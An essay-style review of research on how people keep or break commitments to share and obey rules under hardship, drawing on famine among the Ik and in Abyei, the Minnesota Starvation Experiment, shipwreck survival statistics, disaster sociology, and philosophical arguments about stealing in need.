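Townsend and her colleagues compared the Ik with other societies by having 120 Ik adults play the dictator game with 2,000 shillings, about a day's wage. On average they gave away 30%, slightly more than the average in Engel's pooled experiments. The most common choice was to give nothing, which many players elsewhere also do.

However, the 30% average combines four versions of the game. In two, the researchers first asked players whether earth spirits punish people who do not share. In two, they said that the recipient was in need, perhaps old and hungry. The 30 players who heard neither prompt gave only 23%, significantly less than those who heard both. The average across 17 comparable studies elsewhere was 35%, and the researchers calculated that a new society could be expected to give between 19% and 52%. At 23%, the Ik were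 near the bottom of this range, though it is so wide that few societies would fall outside it.

The game may make the Ik look less generous than they are. Cash is scarce in their villages, and people may need it for medical treatment. They are also more used to sharing food. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari also give little in these games but share a great deal in daily life. Townsend's observations over many months are probably a better guide than the games, although a visitor sees only some of what people do.

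#### Was it famine or culture?

Townsend and colleagues conclude that famine caused the selfishness Turnbull saw among the Ik of Uganda, and that generosity returned when the famine ended. In Baylor University's *‘Selfish and Loveless’ Society in Uganda Really Is Not*, Townsend says outsiders who trusted Turnbull's flawed research have misrepresented the Ik.

The conclusion is probably right, but a study that began fifty years later cannot establish all of it. Nobody measured how much the Ik shared before the famine, so we do not know whether sharing has returned to its earlier level. The average player in Townsend's games was 34 and had not been born when Turnbull was there. The results show that the Ik are generous today, but not that the people who stopped sharing in the 1960s started again. They also cannot show which of Turnbull's stories were true.

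Later accounts of the Ik count heavily against Turnbull's theory that long scarcity makes a culture selfish. The Ik have remained poor, and they went through another famine and a cholera epidemic in 1981. If Turnbull were right, they should have stayed selfish or become more so. Heine's findings from only two years after that famine suggest that even then they were not living as Turnbull had described.

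Dirks interpreted the events at Pirre as the exhaustion stage of a famine. His interpretation fits the facts well but gives the theory little independent support, because reviewers have used Turnbull's book as evidence for what happens in that stage. The Ik of the 1960s had also lost hunting land and faced armed raids, so their case cannot show what hunger does by itself.

### The Minnesota Starvation Experiment

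In November 1944 the physiologist Ancel Keys began a study at the University of Minnesota that came closer to isolating the effects of hunger. The US Army funded it to learn how to feed starving civilians after the war. Keys recruited 36 healthy young men, all conscientious objectors. Many belonged to pacifist churches and wanted to do something useful during the war (Kalm and Semba, 2005, *They starved so that others be better fed*).

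The men ate normally for three months. For the next six, they ate a restricted diet of potatoes, turnips, macaroni and thin soup, and had to walk 22 miles a week. They lost about a quarter of their body weight. Keys then gradually increased their food over another three months, while his staff kept recording their physical and mental condition.

#### Mood and company

The men were lively and good-humoured at first, but within two months of starting the diet their personalities had begun to change. *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation* describes them as irritable, indecisive and unable to concentrate, and reports that some had outbursts of temper or violent urges. Two-thirds felt downhearted, according to *Not the Function of Eating, but Spontaneous Activity and Energy Expenditure*, although some had spells of elation lasting from a few hours to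 several days.

The men also began to avoid each other, saying it was "too tiring" to deal with other people. The laboratory fed every man, so nobody could have been withdrawing to protect his food. This suggests that starving people may neglect their neighbours partly from exhaustion. An observer who saw only that a hungry man had stopped visiting his friends could easily mistake his exhaustion for indifference.

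The men had trouble controlling themselves as well. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* reports that they went on impulsive spending sprees and sometimes took dangerous risks. Months of hunger clearly affected these men's behaviour, whereas missing a single meal has little or no effect on how people treat each other in laboratory experiments.

Most of the changes disappeared when the men ate properly again. *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function Contribute* reports, for example, that scores on a depression test rose sharply during the diet and then returned to normal. More food was probably the main reason for the recovery, but Keys had no comparison group of well-fed men living under the same conditions. The recovery period also coincided with the end of the war and the men's approaching release, which would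 have cheered them up anyway.

#### Who broke the diet

The men had committed to eating only what the laboratory gave them, and most apparently did. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Starvation Experiment of Dr. Ancel Keys, 1944–1945* reports that Keys dismissed two of the 36 for cheating and two more dropped out for health reasons. The other 32 finished. After discovering that a man had broken the diet, Keys introduced a buddy system so that no one could leave the laboratory alone.

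*Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation* gives a different reason for the exclusions, saying that all four men had developed a neurosis brought on by starvation. Both accounts could be true, since a man in that state might well be unable to resist food. If so, it is hard to say whether he broke his commitment or had lost the self-control to keep it.

The low number of dismissals is weak evidence that the other men would have kept the rule without supervision. The buddy system made cheating difficult, and the staff could miss small violations. The men also had strong reasons to comply, since they had volunteered, believed their suffering would help others, and would have let the group down by cheating. When researchers interviewed the 18 surviving men in 2003 and 2004, all of them said they would do it again.

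#### Volunteers and famine victims

Famine victims do not choose to starve, and they do not know when the famine will end. The Minnesota volunteers knew the date they would eat normally again, and they knew doctors were watching over them. They also had more food, at 1,600 to 1,800 calories a day. *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* notes that some victims of the war in Europe had lived for years on 400 to 800 calories a day or less.

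More importantly, the men had no hungry children and no neighbours asking for food. They never had to decide whether to share a meal that could keep only one person alive. The experiment shows that starvation makes people withdrawn, irritable and impulsive even when they are safe, which would make sharing harder, but it does not show how many of these men would have stolen food or turned away a relative in a famine. Their good conduct is also uncertain evidence of how famine victims behave, because the building they were in never ran out of food.

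### What remains after the famine

Survivors of a famine in Abyei, on the border between Sudan and South Sudan, felt a great deal of guilt afterwards, which suggests that people can stop sharing while still believing in it. In 1988, militias backed by the Sudanese government burned homes and seized cattle there, and many people starved. The World Peace Foundation's *Guilt, shame, and maternal agency*, written by a member of a local family, describes people who died while close relatives still had cows. Some of those relatives later left the area because they could not bear the shame.

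This looks much more like breaking a commitment than revising it. The relatives may have been ashamed mainly of what others thought of them, but others could hardly have condemned them unless the community still believed in sharing. In the World Peace Foundation's *Gender and Famine*, Alex de Waal observes that survivors often blame themselves for failing to share the little they had with their families, though he thinks the blame belongs to the people who caused the famine. Guilt also does not prove that someone did wrong, since a parent with too little food for two children may have had no good choice.

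Sharing did not stop everywhere in Abyei. One chief told his wives to give milk to anyone who asked, and told a niece to lend two of her cows to a neighbour, who returned them when the famine was over. The famine led some people to let relatives die, but others could still make a promise and keep it. Those who helped had cattle, but so did some who refused, so how much food a family had does not fully explain whether it helped.

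How people treat each other in a famine depends greatly on how severe it is and how long it lasts. Someone who visited a community during the alarm stage might think its people unusually generous, while someone who visited the same community during the exhaustion stage, perhaps only a few months later, might decide that they had no morals at all.

A collapse in sharing need not be permanent. In the late nineteenth century, drought and epidemics killed so many Maasai and so much of their livestock that they call the period Emutai, "the wiping out". Social relations broke down and people fought each other to survive. When conditions improved, the Maasai rebuilt their society and resumed their partnerships for sharing cattle.

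A good harvest is not enough for recovery if people have lost what they need to support themselves and each other. In Watts's account, Hausa families first responded to hunger in ways that were easy to reverse, such as eating wild foods and borrowing from relatives. Later they sold their tools and land, and some left for good. Thomas and colleagues therefore argue that help should arrive before families have to sell or leave. In 2017, a large relief effort reached Somalia in time to keep conditions just short of famine, while Unity State in South Sudan, which had followed a similar course, fell into famine.

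## Why sudden danger and war often bring out cooperation, and for whom

Famine wears down cooperation over months. Shipwrecks, fires and earthquakes give people only minutes or hours to act, and sociologists who study disasters have mostly found people cooperating. Economists who count shipwreck survivors have found some support for the opposite expectation, that fear makes people drop their commitments at once.

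### The Titanic and the Lusitania

The Titanic struck an iceberg in April 1912 and took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink. A German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania in May 1915, and it sank in 18 minutes. Each carried about 2,000 people, of whom 60% to 70% died. Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* reports that both captains ordered their crews to put women and children in the lifeboats first.

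The order seems to have made a difference on only one of the ships. *Every man for himself* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) gives the following survival rates, calculated from passenger and crew lists.

| Group | Titanic | Lusitania |
|---|---|---|
| Women and girls | 73% | 37% |
| Men and boys | 21% | 40% |
| Children under 16 | 50% | 32% |
| First class | 62% | 39% |
| Second class | 42% | 38% |
| Third class | 25% | 36% |
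| Crew | 24% | 42% |

The economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler think time explains the difference. Kluger, in *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, describes how they compared other passengers with the group they expected to have the worst chances: third-class passengers aged 35 or over travelling without children. On the Titanic, women aged 16 to 35 were 48 percentage points more likely to survive than this reference group, while men of the same age were about 7 points less likely. On the Lusitania, young women were 10 points more likely to survive than the reference group, and young men 8 points more likely. Children had a 31-point advantage over this group on the Titanic but none on the Lusitania.

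Frey and colleagues argue that mortal danger sets off a surge of adrenaline, during which people just try to escape. They argue that people follow social norms again once the surge has passed, and that the Titanic sank slowly enough for this to happen. But they also say the surge lasts only a few minutes, in which case it could have faded well before the Lusitania sank.

The two sinkings differed in other ways. The Lusitania's passengers were crossing a war zone, and they knew what had happened to the Titanic. According to Live Science's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, the Lusitania tipped so far that half the lifeboats swung out of reach and the other half were hard to launch. Strong, agile people would have had an advantage in those conditions even if everyone had behaved well.

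The effect of class is harder to interpret. On the Titanic, where the lifeboats hung on a deck normally reserved for first class, first-class passengers were 44 percentage points more likely to survive than the reference group. On the Lusitania, Frey and colleagues found that they were 11.5 points less likely to survive. The raw survival rates show no such disadvantage, so this result presumably depends on how the researchers adjusted for other differences between passengers.

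Leadership could also explain why so many women survived the Titanic. Thomas Kolditz, a behavioural scientist at the US Military Academy, told CBS News that the time explanation was plausible but underestimated the role of leaders. Officers on the Titanic reportedly shot at men who disobeyed the order, so some of the men who stood back may have been afraid of the officers rather than following a norm.

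### Eighteen shipwrecks

Two ships are too few to show which of these differences mattered. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) therefore covers 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. Its main analysis leaves out the Titanic and the Lusitania because the ideas it tests came mostly from those two ships.

On the other 16 ships, 17.9% of women survived, compared with 34.6% of men. Children seem to have fared worst. Across all 18 disasters, women had a clear advantage on only two ships, the Titanic and HMS Birkenhead, and a clear disadvantage on 11. Women made up just 1.4% of the Birkenhead's passengers.

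Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, although their duty was to get the passengers off safely. Nine of 16 captains went down with their ships. Women's survival rate relative to men's was 10 to 15 percentage points lower on British ships than on others, despite British men's reputation for chivalry at sea.

The speed of the sinking made no detectable difference. Elinder and Erixson counted a sinking as quick if it took less than about 30 minutes for a ship of average size, and allowed more time for larger ships. Women did 0.5 to 3 points better relative to men in quick sinkings, which could easily be chance. On the same measure, the Titanic and the Lusitania differ by about 55 points. With so few ships, the study could have missed a modest effect of time, but if time explained the difference between those two, some sign of it should have appeared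 on the others.

The captain's order may have mattered more. When all the explanations were tested together, women's survival rate relative to men's was 9.6 percentage points higher on ships where the captain ordered "women and children first". When the order was tested alone, it had almost no effect. Only three ships in the main sample are counted as having had the order. On one of them, the Arctic, every woman and child died after crewmen and male passengers took most of the places in the boats.

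The researchers' coding of the orders is also questionable. They treat the Norge, a Danish emigrant ship that sank in 1904, as having had no order, although their own account says the captain gave one. They found no sign that anyone enforced it, but they express the same doubt about the Lusitania's order and still count it. Only 10% of the women on the Norge survived, compared with 29% of the men, so counting the captain's order would probably have reduced the estimated effect.

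### What survival figures reveal about motives

Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave when their lives are at risk. They reason that men are on average stronger and faster, so if everyone tries to save themselves, men should survive at a higher rate than women. If men give way to women, that gap should shrink or reverse. A large survival disadvantage for women is therefore evidence that men did not give way.

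Some individual wrecks support this conclusion. When the Italian liner Principessa Mafalda sank slowly off Brazil in 1927, 40 of the 42 people in the first lifeboat to leave were reportedly crew, and they did not go back for passengers. Yet 73% of the women and 74% of the men on board survived, so you could not infer the crew's behavior from the survival rates alone.

In other disasters many women died for reasons unrelated to men's selfishness. When the Atlantic hit a rock off Nova Scotia in 1873, water flooded the compartment where the single women were sleeping, while the single men, at the other end of the ship, had more time to get out. None of the 235 women known to have been on board survived. On the Vestris in 1928, the crew put women and children into separate boats. One of these sank, and two were still hanging from the ship when it went down. On the Princess Victoria in 1953, the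 sea smashed a lifeboat full of mostly women and children against the hull. No woman or child survived, although witnesses described passengers and crew helping each other. On the last two ships, people may have died because others gave them a place in a boat.

The crew's higher survival rate is just as ambiguous. When the Empress of Ireland sank in 14 minutes in 1914, 59% of the crew survived but only 21% of the passengers. The captain had called all hands on deck just before the collision, while most passengers were asleep below. The official inquiry found no selfishness or cowardice among the crew.

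The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is a useful comparison because researchers had surveyed families in the Indonesian provinces of Aceh and North Sumatra before it struck. Women, children and older people were the least likely to survive there too. But *Mortality, the Family and the Indian Ocean Tsunami* (Frankenberg and colleagues, 2011) found that a person's chances of survival depended on who else was in the household. The pattern suggests that men tried to help their wives, parents and children, and women tried to help their children. *How Women Were Affected by the Tsunami* (MacDonald, 2005) reports that some women died because they stayed behind to look for relatives, and that many could not swim or climb trees. The wave also came on a Sunday morning, when women in Aceh were at home near the shore and many men were out on errands. When a tsunami struck Japan on a weekday afternoon in 2011,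 *Mortality in the 2011 Tsunami in Japan* found no difference in survival between the sexes.

People on sinking ships may also have tried to help their families. Elinder and Erixson themselves found that passengers travelling in a group were less likely to survive than those travelling alone, as one would expect if people went back for their companions or waited for them.

Elinder and Erixson's data show that the Titanic was unusual and don't support the idea that norms need time to take hold. But the data don't show that most men abandoned a commitment to put others first. To find out how people treated one another, researchers need to know what those people did before they died or escaped.

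### Panic and looting

After the Second World War, the US military paid university researchers to study how civilians behave in disasters. The researchers found little panic or aggression, although officials had expected both, according to *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster*.

Many sociologists define panic as flight in which people ignore even their strongest obligations, as when parents leave young children behind. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, reviews decades of research and concludes that such flight is very rare, usually brief, and seldom involves more than a handful of people. Some of the best evidence comes from disasters where panic would seem most likely. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a crush at a rock concert that killed 11. Most of the people caught in them were frightened but cooperated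 and responded sensibly, rather than competing ruthlessly to escape.

News reports are a poor guide to how common panic is. When a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional report of a nuclear accident, other media announced within an hour that people were panicking. A survey later found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the report, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and none had fled. However, because so few people believed the report, the case can't show how they would have behaved in a real accident.

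Looting is also less common after disasters than people believe. In surveys after disasters, 70% to 90% of people typically say they have heard stories of looting, but *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1994) finds that often none occurs. The few looters tend to be outsiders, sometimes including members of the security forces sent to prevent looting, and they usually take things of little value. Ordinary crime also falls during the emergency. Some of that drop occurs because police have more urgent work than recording minor offences, but surveys of residents do not suggest an unrecorded rise in crime.

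Rescuers do break the law during disasters, forcing their way into locked buildings to look for survivors and ignoring traffic rules to get the injured to hospital. Nobody involved, including the police, regards this as crime. In the terms used for the hungry thief, these are exemptions, and someone who only counted broken locks would mistake them for a collapse of respect for property.

#### Where the pattern fails

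Quarantelli limits these conclusions to the emergency itself and to urban, industrialised societies. Where theft is already common and people do little to punish it, it may continue after a disaster. Fraud can also become widespread once the immediate danger has passed, as people make false damage claims, obtain relief supplies illegally and take money for repairs they never carry out.

The best-known exception is St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. As in a riot, local people looted openly and with their neighbours' support. Quarantelli attributes this to a very rare combination of social circumstances. The storm destroyed most of the buildings on an island that already had severe inequality, high crime and a distrusted police force. It is hard to say how much of the looting came from the hurricane and how much from the conditions before it.

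Researchers who drew on interviews, documents and direct observation found that helping was by far the most common response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans in 2005, despite many media reports of violence and looting. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* cites this research and describes another study in which recent evacuees still cooperated substantially in experimental games.

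### How a shared threat binds strangers

The social psychologist John Drury argues that strangers help each other in an emergency because the shared threat leads them to see themselves as members of one group. Passengers on a train or a ship, for example, ordinarily see themselves as separate individuals or families. People who identify with a group tend to care what happens to its members. In an emergency, they also come to expect help from each other, which makes it easier to act together. On this account, people in danger keep their commitments to others, and extend to anyone in the same trouble commitments they would normally reserve for people close to them.

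Drury tested some of these ideas by studying the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in January 2012 with 4,229 people on board. Thirty-two died. *Cooperative and competitive behaviour among passengers during the Costa Concordia disaster* (Bartolucci, Casareale and Drury, 2020) relies mainly on 49 statements that passengers gave to the court. The captain left early, and waiters, cooks and cleaners ran much of the evacuation without proper training. The passengers nevertheless helped one another, and the researchers think this may have saved lives.

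The statements are limited evidence because they come from about 1% of the people on board, all survivors, and witnesses may prefer to remember helping rather than pushing. But the witnesses did describe people competing in one place, near the lifeboats, which they would have had little reason to mention if they had wanted to make everyone look good.

The writer Rebecca Solnit looks at several earthquakes, explosions and storms and concludes, as *Theorizing disaster communitas* summarises her view, that disasters reveal us to be generous and resourceful. Colin Turnbull saw the Ik of Uganda during a famine and thought their behaviour revealed our selfishness. Neither situation is better evidence than the other of what people are really like. The first days after an earthquake and the last months of a famine make very different demands, and the same people might behave well in one and badly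 in the other.

### Cooperation after war

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), a review by the economist Michal Bauer and colleagues, found that people more affected by wartime violence were consistently more generous and cooperative in experimental games than people less affected. The review combined 16 papers covering countries such as Sierra Leone, Uganda, Tajikistan, Georgia and Israel. The finding is notable because war combines sudden danger with grief, loss and enemies who intend the harm, which could easily have made people trust and help others less.

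This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because armed groups may target the people who are most active in their communities, and people with weak ties to their neighbours may be the first to leave. Either would make the survivors who stayed in violent areas look more cooperative even if violence changed nobody. The games also took place after people had experienced the violence, in some cases years later, so they show how people behave afterwards and provide little evidence of how they treat one another during the fighting.

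Much of the increased cooperation may extend only to a person's own group. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, Bauer and other researchers found that people who had experienced more of a war as children or young adults shared more equally with members of their own group, but no more equally with outsiders. Bauer and colleagues warn that closer communities need not make peace more likely. A village whose people cooperate more may take better care of its widows and also fight neighboring villages more effectively.

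Violence does not always strengthen even these local ties. In Osh, Kyrgyzstan, ethnic Kyrgyz rioters killed more than 400 Uzbeks in 2010. The political scientists Anselm Hager, Krzysztof Krakowski and Max Schaub later found that Uzbeks in the neighbourhoods that had suffered most were less generous, both to Kyrgyz and to other Uzbeks. In interviews, victims said that their own people had abandoned them. This counts against the view that an enemy automatically unites a group. It fits Drury's account, in which people have to feel that they are facing the danger together, because some Uzbeks' streets burned while others stayed safe.

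### When threat makes people favour their own

Parochialism could be a reaction to any threat, or it could depend on the kind of threat. The evidence from shortages is mixed. Civai and colleagues cite experiments in which white Americans shared less with black people when resources were scarce. They also cite a meta-analysis suggesting that reminders of scarcity increase cheating only when it benefits the cheater's own group. Yet the Thai and Guatemalan farmers favoured insiders less in the lean season than in better times.

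Sudden disasters provide some evidence that frightened people do not always put their own group first. If they did, ships' crews should have favoured passengers of their own nationality, but Elinder and Erixson found that people of the same nationality as the ship were no more likely to survive than foreigners. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from survival figures, which are a poor measure of selfishness. People in the tsunami seem to have helped their own families before strangers, which is also a kind of favouritism, though few people would criticise it.

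A plausible explanation for these results is that people cooperate with those they see as being on their side against the danger. A flood or a fire threatens everyone in its path, so that group can include strangers. In a war, the danger comes from other people, so the group excludes them. The farmers' lean season was more like a flood, because it affected neighbouring villages in much the same way, while white and black Americans who divide scarce resources may see themselves as rivals. This fits the cases here, but I know of no study that has tested it by exposing similar people to different kinds of threat.

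### Shared dangers and scarce places

Whether people cooperate in danger depends partly on whether one person's escape makes another's less likely. Suppose 20 people are trying to leave a burning hall through a jammed door, and it takes five of them to force it open. Anyone who pushes improves their own chances along with everybody else's, so even a selfish person has a reason to help. Now suppose the door opens onto a jetty with a single ten-seat boat. Each person who boards leaves someone else without a place, and anyone who steps aside may die. The people are just as frightened in both cases, but keeping a commitment to others requires a far greater sacrifice in the second.

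People on the Costa Concordia behaved much as this example suggests. Andrea Bartolucci told Reid (2021), in *Don't panic! The comforting lessons from a sinking ship*, that passengers competed when they saw a way out and sensed it would soon close. Once they were in the lifeboats, they cooperated again to lower the boats into the water. They were not yet safe, but they were no longer competing for seats.

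Quarantelli similarly reports that people flee in panic only if they think they can still escape. Those who believe they are completely trapped, as in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine, do not panic, although they have at least as much reason to be afraid. This suggests that fear alone is not enough to destroy people's restraint.

Self-interest can explain why the person pushing at the door helps, but usually not why someone stops to carry an injured stranger. Drury's idea of shared identity explains that kind of help better. Yet passengers who had been helping each other on the Costa Concordia still competed for places in the boats. It seems that identifying with others can lead people to accept some risk for strangers, but often not the near-certain loss of their own place.

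The same distinction helps explain why famine, in which sharing shrinks as food runs out, can end so differently from an earthquake. After an earthquake, people can dig out their neighbours without giving up anything they need to survive. In a severe famine, whatever one family eats leaves less for others. Many crises contain both problems, and the balance between them can change. Survivors of a flood may rescue each other on the first day and compete for relief supplies a month later. The pandemic in Kenya was a danger everyone faced, but it also cut incomes, and contagion made it risky to get close enough to help.

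Leaders can sometimes keep people in shared danger from competing with each other. On the Costa Concordia, the crew held back information about what had happened, which delayed the evacuation. As the ship tilted further, the lifeboats on one side became unusable, leaving passengers to compete for fewer places. Bartolucci thinks it is a mistake to lie to people to prevent panic, and recommends telling them as much as possible as early as possible.

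## When breaking a rule in need is excused, and when it is justified

People who steal food or take the last seats in a lifeboat can usually give a reason for what they did. Some offer an excuse, conceding that the act was wrong but denying that they deserve full blame, perhaps because they were too hungry to think. Others offer a justification, claiming that the act was right in the circumstances. For example, a driver who misses an appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital has broken a promise for a good reason. An exemption differs from both because the rule never covered the case, so nobody broke it.

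Only an excuse concedes a moral failure. How fragile people's commitments look under hardship therefore depends partly on which of their reasons are sound.

### Excuses that come before the act

The sociologists Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, tried to explain why young offenders break laws they seem to believe in. A leading theory held that delinquents had their own code, which reversed respectable values. Sykes and Matza objected that many young offenders feel guilt or shame when caught, admire honest people, and refuse to steal from friends. Someone who thought theft was admirable would have little reason to do any of this. They admit that much of their evidence comes from the impressions of people who worked with offenders.

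Sykes and Matza's explanation of offending starts from the fact that few rules hold without exception. People who think killing is wrong usually allow soldiers to kill in battle, and many think it right to take and distribute scarce goods when a community is in acute need. Criminal law also accepts defences such as insanity and self-defence. In their account, offenders stretch these exceptions to cover cases that the law and most other people would reject, which neutralises the guilt that would otherwise hold them back. The table lists the five techniques Sykes and Matza describe, with an example of how each might sound in hard times.

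| Technique | Claim | Example in hardship |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Outside forces caused the act | "I lost my job. What else could I do?" |
| Denial of injury | Nobody really suffered | "A supermarket won't miss a few eggs." |
| Denial of the victim | The victim deserved it | "He doubled his prices when the harvest failed." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The critics are no better | "The officials who call us thieves sold the relief grain." |
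| Appeal to higher loyalties | Someone else had a stronger claim | "My children hadn't eaten." |

The psychologist Albert Bandura later developed a similar theory, moral disengagement, largely to explain how ordinary people take part in serious cruelty. He thought that people normally behave well because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't, but that they can selectively switch off this self-condemnation. Several of the ways he described of doing this match those of Sykes and Matza, but others are new. People can give the act a milder name, as when a hungry labourer "borrows" grain with no prospect of returning it. They can compare it with something worse, such as a landlord's fraud. They can spread the blame across a crowd that is emptying a warehouse together. They can also think of the victims as less than human, as townspeople may when they drive starving refugees away from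 a well.

Sykes and Matza argue that such reasoning often comes before the act and makes it possible, though we usually think of it as something people do afterwards to feel better. They had little direct evidence for this. The die game run by Bicchieri and colleagues provides some, because people who knew they would play tended to call lying widespread before they had told any lies.

An excuse suggests that a person has breached a commitment without revising it, because someone who saw nothing wrong with stealing would not need to add that the shop could afford it. But people also make excuses to satisfy a judge or a police officer whose rules they don't share. Guilt that persists despite the excuse is better evidence that they still hold the commitment, and Sykes and Matza report that young offenders often feel such guilt. Making excuses could also lead a person to revise the commitment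 over time. Someone who has said for years that shops can afford the loss may eventually stop counting shoplifting as theft.

Some of the statements in the table could also be true. A parent whose children have not eaten may be describing a real exemption from the rule. Sykes and Matza deliberately set aside whether offenders' claims are valid and ask only how those claims reduce guilt, so their theory cannot be used to tell a bad excuse from a good reason.

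### Feeling owed

People who feel poor may come to believe they are entitled to cheat. *Financial deprivation selectively shifts moral standards and compromises moral decisions* (Sharma, Mazar and colleagues, 2014) describes a pilot survey and five experiments on this. The researchers first asked people whether money troubles excuse wrongdoing. In *The Financial Insecurity Bias*, an interview with strategy+business, Sharma reports that people overwhelmingly said no. Respondents also said that feeling poor would not change their own behaviour, and that others who did wrong because they felt poor deserved no leniency.

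Participants who actually felt deprived cheated more for money and judged other deprived people who cheated for money less harshly. They had also become more willing to accept deprivation as a reason for wrongdoing, and this change statistically accounted for these effects. The effect on cheating weakened when participants knew that cheating could not improve their position, when their deprivation seemed fair or deserved, and when cheating itself seemed unfair.

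The economic model of cheating explains why the participants would not cheat when it could not help them, but not why it matters whether they deserved to be poor, since five dollars buys as much food either way. A sense of entitlement explains this better. These participants seem to have cheated partly to correct what they saw as an injustice.

They may also have briefly changed their minds about what is wrong, as Holton thinks people do when they give in to temptation. Their leniency towards other deprived cheats suggests that they were applying a principle rather than just making an exception for themselves. But someone who plans to use an excuse has a reason to accept it from others.

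Lilleholt and colleagues detected no effect of feeling deprived in their large experiments, so any general effect is probably small. A shortage may matter more when people resent it. In Kenya, questions about savings and debts seemed to increase cheating only during the crisis, perhaps because they reminded people of a grievance as well as a need.

#### Unequal pay and envy

Experiments on unequal pay support the idea that resentment matters. Elbæk and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Leslie John and others in which people on a low rate of pay cheated more only when they knew a higher rate was available. Their pay was the same either way, but knowing about the higher rate made it look worse.

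Two 2009 studies by Francesca Gino and Lamar Pierce suggest that envy contributes to dishonesty. In *The abundance effect*, people cheated more often when they could see a large amount of money nearby, which also made them envious of wealthy others. In *Dishonesty in the Name of Equity*, a lottery made some participants richer than their partners, and the two could then help or hurt each other dishonestly. Their choices could not be fully explained by financial self-interest, and emotional reactions to the inequality also played a part.

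These findings need independent support. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. Gino's collaborators then began checking the data behind their joint work. For the first experiment in the lottery paper, Many Co-Authors' *Living #130* records that Gino was involved in collecting the data and that the co-author did not have the raw data. This makes the result harder to check, though it does not show that anything was wrong with the experiment.

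*When Foul Play Seems Fair* (Galeotti, Kline and Orsini, 2017) provides some of that support. In its experiments, people were more dishonest when their pay did not reflect what they deserved. When lying could not change how money was divided, undeserved pay increased dishonesty only if it also left some people with less than others. Arbitrary treatment apparently did not make people lie in that case unless they also saw someone else doing better.

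In *A Lack of Material Resources Causes Harsher Moral Judgments* (2014), Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau use a large international survey and further research to argue that people with fewer resources judge harmful behaviour more harshly because they are less able to cope with its effects. This is compatible with what Sharma and colleagues found, though the two findings seem to conflict. A family with one sack of grain has more reason than a rich family to condemn a grain thief, but may still sympathise with a hungry person who steals from a merchant. Poor people who excuse some thefts may therefore still care about theft.

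### Taking what the owner does not need

In *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need*, Aquinas argues that a starving person may take bread without committing theft. He bases this on the view that owners are stewards who should use their goods to help people in need, and who by natural law owe whatever they have in excess to the poor. On this view, extreme need makes the bread the hungry person's own property. The same reasoning allows someone to take bread secretly for a starving neighbour.

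Medieval church lawyers had already developed much of this view. *A Shadowy Sort of Right* (Whelan, 2022) traces it to the twelfth-century canonist Huguccio, who argued that property could be both private and common, since owners must share what they do not need when others are in want. Centuries earlier, Basil the Great had called people robbers if they kept spare clothes while others went naked. If Basil was right, a researcher who treats a hungry person's taking of a rich man's bread as the moral failure is blaming the wrong person, because the rich man should have shared it.

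Bierson and Sigourney defend Aquinas's conclusion with imagined cases. Suppose your child is dying, and the only dose of a medicine that would save her belongs to Grushenka, who keeps it as an ornament and refuses to part with it. They assume we would agree that you may take it. Suppose instead that your neighbour Nikolay also has a dying child. If the medicine is yours, you may give it to your own child, even though Nikolay's will die, but if Nikolay owns it, you may not take it.

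One possible explanation is that saving your child outweighs either taking someone's property or letting another child die, but not both at once. Bierson and Sigourney reject this with another case. You own the medicine, but your child can take it only with an antihistamine that Grushenka has and does not need. If you take the antihistamine and treat your child, you have taken someone's property and Nikolay's child will die. Yet this seems permissible, so permissibility apparently depends on whom you take from.

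Another explanation is that taking Nikolay's medicine would kill his child, whereas keeping your own would only let the child die. But suppose a third neighbour, Katerina, owns the medicine and plans to give it to Nikolay. If you tell her that your child is sick too, she will give it to you instead. You may tell her, even though Nikolay's child will then die, but you may not steal the medicine from her, which would have the same result. Bierson and Sigourney conclude that need gives people a claim on things their owners do not need, but not on things their owners need just as much.

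Their argument depends on readers sharing their intuitions, but some parents would feel entitled to take Nikolay's medicine. They also admit that "need" is vague and leave open, for instance, whether you could take the medicine for a chronic but much less serious disease.

Even so, their conclusion implies that the exemption for taking from a surplus covers fewer cases as a famine deepens, because fewer people have a surplus. A poor farmer in northern Nigeria who took grain from a rich lender profiting from the drought might well be exempt. But in a village where every household has six sacks and needs ten, nobody has a surplus, so a family that takes a neighbour's grain is stealing it.

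Courts disagree about how far to accept such claims. Italy's highest court accepted one when it acquitted Roman Ostriakov. Whelan reports that American courts recognise a defence of necessity but tend to limit it to events such as natural disasters, and that several have refused to apply it to economic need. The legal scholars Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal ask why economic disasters should be different. A court might answer that a hurricane is easy to verify and soon over, while many people are poor at any given time. That is a reason to worry about false claims, but not to think a true claim is weaker.

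### When scarcity suspends the rules

David Hume, in *Of Justice*, part of his second *Enquiry* (1751), reaches a similar conclusion about starvation without appealing to natural law. He uses "justice" mainly to mean the rules of property. He argues that these rules bind us only because they are useful, and tests this by imagining conditions in which they would be useless. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, dividing goods into mine and yours would be pointless. People could also use everything in common if they all cared about others as much as themselves.

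Hume then imagines the opposite extreme, a society so short of necessities that no amount of work or thrift could keep most people alive. Property rules exist to make people secure, and since they can no longer do so, he thinks we would readily accept that the rules are suspended and that people may look after themselves. Nobody would call it a crime for shipwreck survivors to seize whatever might save them, or expect people starving in a besieged city to die out of respect for property.

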